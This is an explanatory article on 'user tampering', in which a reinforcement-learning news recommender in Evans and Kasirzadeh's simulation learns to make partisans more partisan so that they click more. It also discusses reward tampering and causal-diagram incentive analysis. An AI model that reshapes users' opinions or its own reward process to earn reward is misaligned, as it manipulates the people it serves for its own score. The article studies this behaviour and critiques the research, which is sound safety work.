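# User tampering by reinforcement-learning recommenders in opinion-polarization simulations

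## What is user tampering, and why would a recommender do it?

User tampering happens when a recommender influences its users' opinions or tastes as a means of increasing their later engagement. The term comes from *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021), a study of news and social media feeds. In the study's simulation, a recommender learned by trial and error on artificial readers to make partisans more partisan and then show them the content they had become more likely to click on. The term applies only when the change in the reader is part of how the recommender earns its reward, so a feed has not tampered with someone just by showing them an article that changes their mind.

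### Recommenders and engagement

A recommender is a system that repeatedly chooses the next item to show a user, such as a post in a social media feed, an article in a news app or a video. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the report of an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, defines engagement as the actions users take on recommended items, such as clicks, likes, comments, reposts and watch time. Platforms funded by advertising have an obvious interest in increasing engagement. According to the report, companies also reward product teams for showing short-term gains in usage.

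The simplest way to get engagement is to estimate how likely the user is to click on each candidate item now and show the item with the highest estimate. A recommender that does this is myopic because it maximizes only the immediate response to its next recommendation. A long-run recommender looks for the sequence of recommendations that gets the most clicks in total over a whole session, or over some other fixed number of recommendations (the horizon). The two behave alike unless an item shown now can change what the user does later.

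Evans and Kasirzadeh give a harmless example. Posts about a certain singer draw unusually high engagement because her fans like to argue in the comments, and a recommender learns to show these posts to people with no interest in the singer, since some of them will become fans. As an invented example, suppose a user clicks on 40% of cooking posts and has only a 10% chance of clicking on a first post about the singer, but seeing that post turns the user into a fan who clicks on half of all later singer posts. Ten cooking posts bring 4 expected clicks, while ten singer posts bring 0.1 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.6. A myopic recommender keeps showing cooking posts because each is more likely to get an immediate click than a first singer post. Over a horizon of two recommendations, singer posts bring fewer expected clicks than cooking posts (0.6 against 0.8). The totals are equal over four recommendations,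 and singer posts bring more from five onwards.

Nobody will lose sleep over a new favourite singer. The arithmetic is the same, though, if the posts are about immigration.

Companies have their own reasons to optimize for more than the next click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes the core problem at the image-sharing platform Pinterest as both predicting what a user will do next and optimizing for longer-term engagement and retention. One of the paper's rewards credits a recommended image with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session, with less credit for later ones. Pinterest has deployed the wider framework in its home feed, search, related images and notifications. The method can be used with ordinary prediction models as well as reinforcement learning,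 so a system that uses longer-term rewards is not necessarily the kind of learner that Evans and Kasirzadeh studied.

### A news feed as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act over a series of steps. The first step is to model the problem as a Markov decision process, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines by five parts. An example is a news app that can show a reader one article at a time from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source.

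- The state is what the recommender has on record at a given moment. For example: four left-wing articles shown, three of them clicked; two right-wing articles shown, neither clicked.
- The action is the choice of the next article, here simply the choice among the three sources.
- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. If the app now shows a fifth left-wing article, the record will read either "five shown, four clicked" or "five shown, three clicked", and the reader's tastes settle how likely each outcome is.
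- The reward is the number that the recommender receives after each step: 1 for a click, 0 for none. Other measures would do, but according to *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) most recommenders of this type reward clicks, viewing time or views.
- The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one.

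A policy is the rule by which the recommender picks its next item, given the state. The aim of learning is a policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current recommendation, r₁ the reward for the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0 only the first term survives and the recommender is myopic. With γ = 0.9, a click on the thirtieth recommendation counts about 5% as much as a click on the first. Evans and Kasirzadeh set γ to 0.999 and ran sessions of thirty recommendations, which leaves the last click worth 97% of the first. Their recommender had practically no reason to prefer a click now to a click later.

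The state does not include the reader's opinions. The recommender has only a record of clicks, while the reader's hidden preferences determine how likely the next click is. *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats problems in which the learner cannot measure the state directly as a variant of the Markov decision process. In a news feed, the articles may also change the hidden preferences during the session. The recommender can learn to favor certain sequences of articles because clicks become more frequent after them, even if it has no information about the change in preferences. Evans and Kasirzadeh trace this route from recommendation through opinion to reward in a causal influence diagram, a graph of an agent's decisions, the variables they affect and its rewards.

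### Q-learning

Their recommender used Q-learning, one of the oldest and simplest reinforcement-learning methods. In its basic form the program keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The number is an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if the recommender takes action a in state s and chooses as well as it can from then on. After each recommendation the program corrects the entry it has just used:

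Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a fresh one. The fresh estimate is the reward just received plus the highest value in the table for the new state.

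Suppose the app shows a right-wing article to a left-wing reader, who ignores it. The old estimate was 4.0, the best entry in the new state is 5.0, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.999:

4.0 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.999 × 5.0 − 4.0) = 4.0995

The estimate has gone up even though the reader did not click, because the recommender has reached a state that led to many clicks in earlier sessions. The update passes some of the value of those clicks back to the article that led there. Repeated over many thousands of sessions, this is enough to produce tampering. The program contains no theory of persuasion or model of the reader's mind, and its designers need not have intended tampering. It could not happen with γ = 0, because only an immediate click could then raise an estimate.

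Large platforms have far too many states for a table, so the systems that Evans and Kasirzadeh had in mind use a neural network instead (deep Q-learning). They deliberately chose plain Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. A neural network might have converged on a decent, harmless policy, leaving it unclear whether tampering would have earned more reward. But the proof assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A feed with hidden preferences does not strictly satisfy that assumption, so the guarantee is somewhat weaker here.

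### Russell's hypothesis

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the idea before the experiment, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that an algorithm that maximizes clicks over the long run can also change users so that they become easier to serve. Most people assume that the way to get clicks is to find out what users like and give them that. Evans and Kasirzadeh credit Russell with the idea and add that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet formalized or demonstrated it.

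This claim has two versions, which are easy to confuse. In the first, the changed users are more predictable. *Human Compatible* gives this version and suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable in what they will click on, which would explain why a click maximizer would push anyone towards an extreme. Wired's *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019), an opinion piece Russell wrote with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg, also describes the algorithms as making people "ever more predictable". In the second version, the changed users simply click more. Russell gave this version in an interview, the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), where he said that the way to maximize clicks is to send people a chain of content that makes them more susceptible to clicking on whatever comes next. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) covers both versions with the worry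 that a machine may gradually mold a person's preferences in directions that make them "easier to satisfy".

If a reader clicks on half of all left-wing articles and half of all right-wing ones, a recommender averages 0.5 clicks per article whatever it shows. If those rates change to 90% for one side and 10% for the other, the reader is no more interested in news on average, but a recommender that shows only the favoured side now averages 0.9 clicks per article. It gains because the reader has become more predictable. If both rates had risen to 70% instead, the recommender would also have gained, but the reader's preference between the two sides would be no easier to predict.

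A recommender that maximizes clicks benefits from predictable users only when their predictability brings more clicks. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but useless to it. Clicks can also increase without users becoming more predictable. If a user's chance of clicking rises from 30% to 70%, they click more than twice as often, but each click is exactly as hard to predict as before. Evans and Kasirzadeh describe the danger as users becoming "easier, more predictable targets", but their simulation is closer to a model of users becoming more likely to click. The reward counts clicks, and showing a partisan an article from the opposing side raises their chance of clicking on their own side's content while leaving the other probabilities unchanged. Evidence that real users become more predictable, or more extreme, would therefore not be enough to show that the mechanism in the simulation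 is at work.

Russell's confidence has also varied. The Wired piece presents the manipulation as already happening everywhere online. In the interview three years later, he said that nobody outside the social media companies can tell what the algorithms are doing to society, because outsiders don't have access to the data, and he based the claim that algorithms learn to manipulate people on "the mathematical models that we've built". The second position is easier to defend. A model can be used to test whether a long-run click maximizer has an incentive to change its users, but it can't settle whether the recommenders on people's phones have learned to do so, because that depends on the particular systems and people involved.

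He also admits that a rule against the practice would be hard to write. A ban on changing users' preferences would rule out too much, since reading the *Financial Times* or getting a university education changes a person's preferences. Asking users does not help much either, because people generally think their new convictions are right. This is a good reason to define tampering by the role the change plays in earning reward, as Evans and Kasirzadeh do, and to leave open whether the change is bad for the person.

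### The central experiment

Evans and Kasirzadeh, then both at the Australian National University, released their paper as a preprint in September 2021. A revised version appeared at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in Montréal, held from 8 to 10 August 2023, and the proceedings came out on 29 August. The conference record reverses the order of the names, listing the paper as Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), *User tampering in reinforcement learning recommender systems*.

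The two abstracts report the same simulation result but draw different conclusions from it. The 2021 abstract concludes that a media recommender built solely with reinforcement learning is "necessarily either unsafe, or almost certainly commercially unviable". The 2023 abstract drops the claim about commercial viability and suggests that safety would require a fundamental shift away from the designs in the recent literature. It also highlights an argument from the preprint's appendix that known remedies for reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the function that scores it, do not carry over to user tampering.

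The recommender first tried out a few articles on each simulated partisan, then showed mostly content from the opposing side, which made the partisan more likely to click on their own side's content. It then served content from the partisan's own side for the rest of the session. It did this to both left-wing and right-wing users, while a simulated centrist, whose preferences no article could shift, got recommendations that matched their initial tastes.

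## What does a causal influence diagram predict about a recommender?

A causal influence diagram shows which variables a recommender could have a reason to influence. Analysts can draw one without knowing how the recommender learns or how strongly articles affect readers. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where they are used to help people choose well. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead assume a machine that already chooses well, as measured by its reward, and work out what it would have reason to influence. Evans and Kasirzadeh applied this method to news feeds and concluded that almost any reinforcement-learning recommender could learn to tamper with its users, a conclusion the method only partly supports.

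### Nodes and arrows

The diagram has three types of node. Decision nodes (squares) represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes (diamonds) represent rewards, and the agent aims to maximize their expected sum. Structure nodes (circles) represent all other variables.

An arrow into a circle or diamond means one variable may directly affect another. An arrow into a square means the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a diamond.

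Omitting an arrow from X to Y is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out any direct effect of X on Y, whereas drawing the arrow only allows for one.

In the running example of Everitt and colleagues, an algorithm decides which posts to show a user, and its reward is the user's clicks. The posts may affect the clicks directly, since some posts are simply more attractive. They may also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks. The graph therefore has two routes from decision to reward:

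posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its decision affects its reward through that variable. This means its expected reward would change if the variable behaved as though the agent had decided differently, while everything else stayed the same.

To put invented numbers on the example, suppose the algorithm can show a political post, which leaves the user agitated, or an apolitical one, which leaves them calm. An agitated user clicks on the political post 60% of the time and a calm user 40% of the time. A calm user clicks on the apolitical post 50% of the time. The best choice is the political post, which brings 0.6 expected clicks. If the user saw the political post but had the opinions that the apolitical post would have left them with, expected clicks would fall to 0.4. Because the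 two figures differ, the algorithm has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. In this example, the effect on opinions also determines which post is best. Without it, the apolitical post would bring more expected clicks than the political one, 0.5 compared with 0.4.

In symbols, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[ U(X_d) | c ] ≠ E[ U | c ]

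where U is the total reward, c is what the agent knows when it decides, and X_d is the value that X would have taken under some alternative decision d. U(X_d) is the reward when X takes that value and the agent's real decision still has all its other effects. An earlier paper whose material went into *Agent Incentives*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, spells out the conditions on c and d: the two sides need to differ only in some situation that can actually arise, and for some alternative decision.

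The definition excludes anything the agent can't affect. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which would benefit greatly if its opponent resigned immediately but can't make that happen. Likewise, posts can't change the opinions a user held before seeing them, so the algorithm has no incentive of this kind on those original opinions, however useful it would be to control them. The definition also excludes side effects. If posts change opinions but opinions don't affect clicks, there is no incentive on opinions, even if the change is large.

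### The path theorem

Everitt and colleagues proved that a graph with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. In the example, opinions lie on such a path, and so do clicks, as they should.

The first half of the proof covers the case where no such path exists. If no chain of arrows leads from the decision to X, then X takes the same value whatever the agent does. If no chain leads from X to the reward, then the decision may change X, but that change does not affect the reward. Either way, the two expectations are equal, whatever numbers we attach to the graph.

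For the other half, suppose that a path does exist. Let every variable on it be either 0 or 1 and copy the variable before it, and set all other variables to 0. Post 1 then produces opinion 1, which produces one click, and post 0 produces opinion 0 and no click. The best decision is post 1, which earns a reward of 1. If the recommender shows post 1 but the user has the opinion that post 0 would have produced, the reward drops to 0, so the incentive exists in this model.

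The proof is valid, but it relies on an unrealistic user whose opinion copies the last post and whose clicks copy that opinion. A model is the graph together with the rules and probabilities that connect its variables, and a graph "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it. The proof shows that one such model exists, but other models with the same graph may not have the incentive.

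The invented example shows how much can vary when the graph stays the same. In each row below, the apolitical post brings 0.5 expected clicks, and the political post is the best choice.

| Expected clicks on the political post | The same post, with opinions as the apolitical post would have left them | Incentive on opinions? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes: the change in opinion brings clicks |
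| 0.6 | 0.6 | No: the change in opinion makes no difference |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes: the change in opinion costs clicks |

In the last row, the algorithm shows the political post in spite of its effect on the user's opinions, and would do better if the user stayed calm. This still satisfies the definition, which only requires the two expectations to differ. An algorithm can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on opinions without having a reason to push them in the direction it does.

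Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) state in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can rule out an agent's incentive to influence something but can never prove that the incentive exists. The theorem is most useful for checking a proposed design. If the graph is right and no path runs through users' opinions, the design gives the recommender no incentive to change them, and designers can establish this without measuring anything.

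Carey and colleagues warn, however, that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. A recommender with an incentive only to lengthen people's sessions might still choose posts that make them angry if those posts keep them online.

### Alice, Bob and the hidden preferences

Evans and Kasirzadeh start with a graph that contains only the parts of the Markov decision process. At step x the recommender has a record S_x of what it has shown and what the user clicked on. It makes a recommendation A_x, and the record becomes S_{x+1}. The reward R_x is computed by comparing the two records. In this graph every path from a recommendation to a reward passes only through records, for example A_x → S_{x+1} → R_x. An incentive to influence the record is harmless and intended, since the designers want the record to fill with clicks.

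Evans and Kasirzadeh then show that this graph is incomplete, using the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined the same platform. Both have clicked on the same three recommended articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Next, the platform recommends an article about federal politics to each of them.

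Alice is surely more likely to click. But in the naive graph, the next record depends only on the current record and the recommendation, which are the same for both students. The difference must come from something the recommender has no record of, so Evans and Kasirzadeh add the user's hidden preferences, θ^T, with an arrow from the preferences at step x to the record at step x+1.

A designer cannot remove this arrow by choosing a different record. To learn from the longer-term effects of its choices, a recommender needs some record of how its recent recommendations have done, and the user's preferences affect any such record. Rewarding something richer than clicks, such as the time a user spends on an article, adds nodes to the graph but leaves the arrow in place.

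They also add an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later preferences, because what people read affects what interests them afterwards. This completes a new kind of path:

A_x → θ^T_{x+1} → S_{x+2} → R_{x+1}

Showing an article changes the reader's preferences. The changed preferences affect whether the reader clicks on the next article, the record shows whether they clicked, and the recommender receives the reward. Preferences may also carry over from one step to the next, so longer paths lead from the same article to rewards much later in the session.

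The path explains why a myopic recommender has no incentive to tamper. The changed preferences can affect rewards only from R_{x+1} onward, and a recommender that maximizes R_x alone has no utility node among those rewards.

The Alice and Bob example justifies only one of the two new arrows. It requires only that two people with the same record can have different tastes, so it would work even if nobody's preferences ever changed. The arrow that matters for tampering runs from recommendations to preferences. Evans and Kasirzadeh appeal to intuition for this arrow and acknowledge that they have no precise model of the effect. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues had already used a hidden quantity Θ^T for whatever an agent doesn't know about how its world works, but in their diagram it is fixed and no action affects it. If preferences were fixed in the same way, no path would run from a recommendation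 through preferences to a reward, and the theorem would rule out tampering.

Reading surely changes some people's interests at times, so the arrow belongs in the graph. But the arrow doesn't show how common or how large the effect is. It is correct whether one article in a thousand shifts one reader slightly or every article shifts every reader a lot.

### When is tampering learnable?

Evans and Kasirzadeh need a stronger concept than an instrumental control incentive, so they use the instrumental goal from the reward-tampering paper. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. Unlike the incentive, this specifies the direction of change that benefits the agent. Making the user agitated is an instrumental goal in the first row of the table above, but not in the last row, where agitation reduces the number of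 clicks.

In the paper's Definition 1, user tampering is "learnable" for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden preferences at one or more steps. A recommender for which tampering is learnable might still never learn it, perhaps because its training was too short, so the paper uses a separate definition for a recommender that actually exploits tampering.

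The definition is sensible, but the graph alone doesn't show that a recommender meets it. Evans and Kasirzadeh write that an instrumental control incentive on preferences is "clearly present", but the theorem shows only that the graph admits one. They are more careful in the next step, saying that the recommender *may* have an instrumental goal *if* users with particular preferences bring more reward. By the end of the paper, however, they describe learnable tampering as "practically uniformly present" among leading recommenders of this type. No diagram could establish that, because it depends on whether real recommendations shift real preferences in a direction that brings more clicks.

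The stronger claim is defensible. If articles affect preferences and preferences affect clicks, influencing preferences would fail to increase clicks only if the effects cancelled out exactly, which would be a strange coincidence. So nearly every recommender that maximizes clicks over a long horizon probably has some incentive to influence preferences.

The incentive may be tiny, and the diagram doesn't show its size. Suppose that showing an article gets the recommender 0.3 fewer expected clicks now than the best alternative, and that twenty recommendations remain. The article is worth showing only if it raises the expected clicks on each of them by more than 0.015 on average. If the true effect is 0.001, the recommender has an instrumental goal to change the reader's preferences, and tampering counts as learnable, but the goal will only affect choices between articles that were otherwise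 almost equally good. If the true effect is 0.1, it will dominate the recommender's behaviour. The diagram is the same in both cases. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that their results won't help to compare the strength of different incentives.

The graph also doesn't show which way a recommender would push users. If moderates clicked more than partisans, the same graph would describe a recommender that gains by making users more moderate. Predicting polarization requires specific assumptions about how users respond.

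### Tampering with the transition function

Evans and Kasirzadeh describe user tampering as tampering with the transition function, the part of the Markov decision process that gives the probability of each next state. They argue that a recommender that changes the user is not interfering with its own reward function, even though the user's response decides whether a recommendation earns a reward.

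The reward-tampering paper has a simple example of the other kind. The designers want an agent to gather diamonds on a grid. Two tiles control whether rocks and diamonds count for or against the agent, and it can flip each setting by standing on the tile. An agent that maximizes its reward changes this scoring rule so that rocks and diamonds both count in its favour, and then collects both.

The news feed's scoring rule gives 1 for a click both before and after the tampering, and the clicks that the recommender gains are real. The tampering changes how likely the reader is to click, which is part of the transition function (hence the T in θ^T). Another difference is that the grid's designers had a correct setting in mind, which stays the same whatever the agent does, whereas a reader's preferences have no fixed original because the recommendations help form them.

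Everitt, Hutter and colleagues see this somewhat differently. Their introduction mentions the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotional state to get more likes. If this is true, and the intended task is to serve useful content, they count it as present-day algorithms tampering with their reward process. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because they also point out that nobody can identify reward-function tampering from a Markov decision process alone. Someone first has to say which part of the world counts as the reward function. If likes are meant to measure usefulness, the user's judgement is part of the measuring instrument and the algorithm has distorted it, but if likes are simply the goal, the user is part of the environment. The second description fits better when the reward is literally a count of clicks, as it is for Evans and Kasirzadeh.

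The distinction between user tampering and reward tampering matters because the same remedies don't all work for both. Evans and Kasirzadeh examine four designs from the reward-tampering paper that remove an agent's incentive to interfere with its reward function. Three of them assume that the hidden quantity behind the reward doesn't affect the next state of the world. In a news feed, this would mean deleting the arrow from the user's preferences to the next record, but the example of Alice and Bob shows that this arrow is necessary. The fourth design, which rewards predicted clicks instead of actual ones, doesn't need this assumption.

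### From one decision to a whole session

The theorem covers graphs with a single decision, but a recommender makes dozens in a row. So the theorem does not strictly apply to the diagram as drawn, although Evans and Kasirzadeh use it as if it did. Everitt and colleagues mention two ways to close this gap.

One option is to treat the choice of the whole policy as the single decision. The designers run the training process, which produces a policy, and everything afterward follows from that policy. A path still runs from the policy through the user's preferences to the rewards, so the graph admits the incentive. This analysis is correct but rather coarse, because it compares whole policies and doesn't identify which recommendation does the tampering.

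The other is to look at one recommendation at a time and assume a policy for all the later ones. The later recommendations then become ordinary variables that follow a known rule, so the theorem can be applied to the single remaining decision. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) take this approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Their general diagram covers any number of steps and divides the state into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part, such as a person's political beliefs, for which a reward is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm. They mostly assume that the agent can observe the delicate part, but they note that the analysis also works when it can't, so it can also cover hidden preferences.

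The incentive then depends on what we assume about later recommendations. Take another invented reader, who clicks on 50% of left-wing articles and 20% of right-wing ones, and suppose that seeing one right-wing article raises the first figure to 60% and leaves the second unchanged. Showing that article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks at the start. If the recommender shows only right-wing articles afterwards, the change in the reader brings no extra clicks. If it switches back to left-wing articles, each one brings an extra 0.1 expected clicks, so the recommender recovers the loss after three and has a net gain from the fourth.

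Every Q-learning update makes this kind of assumption, that the recommender will go on to choose the articles with the highest current value estimates. Early in training, the recommender has identified few good choices, so an opposing article gets a low estimated value. That value can become high only once the table contains good estimates for what to show a reader who has already seen the article.

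A recommender may also have a more innocent reason to show someone an article they will probably ignore, which is to learn their preferences. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues observe that if a variable can affect the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. If the news app could ask a reader a question whose answer affected only what the app showed next, it would have a reason to ask a revealing question but no reason to want one answer more than another. Preferences are different because they affect clicks directly as well as through the recommender's later choices. Showing a right-wing article to a new reader may therefore both help the recommender find out which side the reader is on and change how the reader responds to later articles.

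## What was simulated, and what did the recommender learn?

To run a simulation, Evans and Kasirzadeh had to specify how strongly recommendations change people and in which direction, which a causal influence diagram does not show. They wrote a rule that makes partisans more partisan whenever they see the other side's content, then trained a recommender on artificial users who follow that rule. They therefore built in the opportunity to tamper, and the experiment tests whether an ordinary learning method rewarded only for clicks will learn to exploit it.

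### The simulated feed

A session consists of 30 recommendations. At each step the recommender picks one of three sources, whose articles are consistently left-wing, centrist and right-wing, respectively. A click earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The discount factor is 0.999.

A simulated user consists only of three hidden preferences, θ^T, which are the probabilities that the user will click on an article from each source. Users never get bored or close the app. The training population has five users, and the program draws one at random for each session.

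| User | Chance of clicking on a left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Even the strong partisans ignore most of their own side's articles at first, so their chance of clicking on them can rise a lot.

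The recommender has no information about which user it has drawn. Its state consists of six counts, the number of articles shown and the number clicked on for each source. Suppose the strong-left user has clicked on one of two left-wing articles and ignored one centrist article. The state is then (2, 1; 1, 0; 0, 0), in the order left, centre, right. If the recommender now shows a right-wing article, the user ignores it with probability 0.9, making the state (2, 1; 1, 0; 1, 0), or clicks on it with probability 0.1, making the state (2, 1; 1, 0; 1, 1). The recommender earns a reward only if the user clicks.

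### The polarization rule

The right-wing article in this example also changes the user. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the program multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a number p, the polarization factor. Likewise, when a right-wing user sees a left-wing article, it multiplies their chance of clicking on right-wing articles by p. Evans and Kasirzadeh draw p at random between 1.01 and 1.10, with a mean of 1.055. At the mean, one opposing article raises the strong-left user's chance from 0.4 to 0.422, and seven raise it to about 0.58. Seven raise the moderate-left user's chance from 0.3 to about 0.44.

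The chance cannot rise above 0.75. Evans and Kasirzadeh call this limit arbitrary and explain that without it some users would end up clicking on every article from their own side, which seemed unrealistic. (The formal definition in their appendix has a limit of 1.0, but their description of the actual runs gives 0.75.)

The rule depends on what the recommender shows, whether or not the user clicks, so an article from the opposing side polarizes a partisan just as much if they ignore it as if they open it. The effect never wears off during the session, and content from the partisan's own side neither strengthens nor weakens it. The centrist has no opposing side, so nothing the recommender does can change them. Evans and Kasirzadeh took the idea from research on real social media users, but they describe their version as highly simplified and say they only wanted an environment in which tampering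 was possible.

### What the recommender did

After training, Evans and Kasirzadeh ran 10,000 evaluation sessions with each of the five users and plotted how often the recommender chose each source at each step. With that many sessions, the standard error of each plotted frequency is at most half a percentage point. For the two left-wing users, the sessions went through three phases:

- In roughly the first quarter, the recommender showed centrist and left-wing articles and so found out what kind of user it had.
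- In roughly the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users click on only one in ten of them.
- In roughly the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on.

The recommender showed right-wing users the reverse, with left-wing articles in the second phase and right-wing articles in the third. It therefore had not simply learned to show everyone right-wing content early.

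The mirror image cannot be perfect at the start, because every session begins with the same empty record. A recommender that always chooses the kind of article with the highest value in its table therefore shows everyone the same kind first. The sessions diverge only once users respond differently.

A few responses are enough to make a reasonable guess at a user's politics. Before the first recommendation, the chance that the user is left-wing is 40%, since two of the five users are. If the recommender shows a left-wing article and the user clicks, Bayes' rule raises this to 64%. A click on another left-wing article raises it to 81%. The recommender does not calculate these probabilities. Its table has a separate entry for each combination of record and source. The entries for records with many left-wing clicks reflect what happened in earlier sessions with such records, most of which involved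 left-wing users.

The centrist got a mixture of sources roughly in proportion to their initial preferences. Evans and Kasirzadeh interpret this as a sign that the recommender had learned that its actions could not change this user, but that may be too generous. A recommender that had identified the centrist would show only centrist articles, for an expected 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. A strictly proportional mixture (half centrist, a quarter from each side) would bring 9. A more modest explanation is that the recommender often can't distinguish the centrist from other users. The centrist clicks on one in five left-wing articles, and after such a click the record looks the same as a left-wing user's. Over 10,000 sessions, chance clicks like these lead to many different records and therefore to a mixture of recommendations.

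### Did it exploit tampering?

Evans and Kasirzadeh formally define the behaviour they were looking for. A recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one state, its learned policy makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations do not affect preferences.

The natural way to check this is to train a second recommender with p fixed at 1, so that opposing articles leave everyone unchanged, and compare the two policies. The paper reports no such run. Evans and Kasirzadeh instead argue that, because showing right-wing articles to left-wing users has a low expected reward, a recommender that does it anyway and then switches to left-wing articles for the rest of the session must be doing so for the later clicks.

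The argument is convincing for the second phase. Without the polarization rule, the only reason to show a right-wing article to a user who is probably left-wing would be to confirm that they are. That might justify one or two articles, but not a quarter of the session. In the first phase, it is harder to tell whether the recommender is checking the user's politics or polarizing the user.

The definition of user tampering is too easy to satisfy. It requires a different recommendation in only one state, and the simulated feed has well over a million states. Many come up so rarely that their entries are mostly noise, so two training runs in the same world would probably produce different recommendations in at least one state. The three-phase pattern is much better evidence than the definition requires, because it appears in the sessions users actually have.

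### The comparison with simpler recommenders

The paper compares the trained recommender's clicks with those of two simpler recommenders, one of which picks a source at random every time. With the strong-left user, the random recommender would average 6 clicks per session if preferences were fixed. Under the polarization rule it averages about 7, since roughly a third of its articles come from the right.

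The other, which Evans and Kasirzadeh use as a baseline for a good policy, works like a simple bandit algorithm (a method that tries several options and then favours the one that has worked best). It recommends the first ten articles at random, then always chooses the source with the highest click rate in the session so far.

This crude baseline earned about as much as the trained recommender. It also polarized users a little. Its ten random articles included 3.3 from the opposing side on average, enough to raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing content from 0.4 to about 0.48. Evans and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these chance effects, which are a preference shift but not tampering, because the baseline chose articles without regard to their effect on later clicks.

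Evans and Kasirzadeh think the similar rewards make the result more worrying. The recommender learned the tampering policy each time they retrained it, even though policies that do not exploit tampering would have earned about as much. They are right that maximizing clicks does not favor a harmless policy over a harmful one that earns the same reward. If the harmful policy earns even slightly more, enough training will tend to produce it.

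But the near-tie can also mean that tampering gains the recommender little in this environment, so designers could prevent it and lose very few clicks. Or training may have stopped before the recommender found the best policy, and a better-trained one would have clearly beaten the baseline, with more tampering or with less. The paper plots the accumulated rewards as curves without giving the totals, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. Whether the recommender had found the best policy depends on the convergence guarantee.

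### Does Q-learning find the best policy here?

Evans and Kasirzadeh chose a table over a neural network because non-deep Q-learning "provably converges towards the optimal policy". Kara and Yüksel (2023) restate the theorem behind this claim in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*. For finite Markov decision processes, under suitable conditions, the values in the table converge to the true optimal values with probability 1.

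Two of the conditions concern the training. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, give them in their usual form. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. And for each entry in the table, the learning rates used over time must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number:

Σ αₙ = ∞ and Σ αₙ² < ∞

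The condition on the first sum ensures that the estimate can move far enough to correct a bad starting value, and the condition on the second ensures that random noise eventually averages out. A rate of 1/n on the n-th visit meets both conditions. A constant rate such as 0.1 fails the second, so the estimates keep fluctuating however long training lasts.

No real training run visits anything infinitely often, so what matters in practice is how large the table is. Each article shown falls into one of six categories (three sources, clicked or ignored), and a record is just the number of articles in each category. The number of possible records after up to 30 articles is

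C(36, 6) = 1,947,792

A session ends after the thirtieth article, so the recommender makes a choice only in the C(35, 6) = 1,623,160 records with 29 articles or fewer. Each record allows three choices, so the table has 4,869,480 entries to learn.

Most of these entries fall late in the session. There are 792 possible records after 7 articles, 15,504 after 15, and 278,256 just before the last article. With three choices for each record, that last step has 834,768 entries, and a session can update only one of them. Trying every final choice once would therefore take at least 834,768 sessions, and in practice vastly more. One of those records belongs to a user who has clicked on 29 right-wing articles out of 29. Even if the recommender showed only right-wing articles, the strong-right user would produce that record less than once in 300 billion sessions.

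The recommender needs good estimates for common records, not for sessions that never happen. The most important are the few early records in which it chooses whether to start showing opposing content. A long enough training run could produce those estimates. The paper does not give the number of training sessions, the learning rate or the exploration method, although Evans and Kasirzadeh have published their code and a trained recommender.

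### What the six counts leave out

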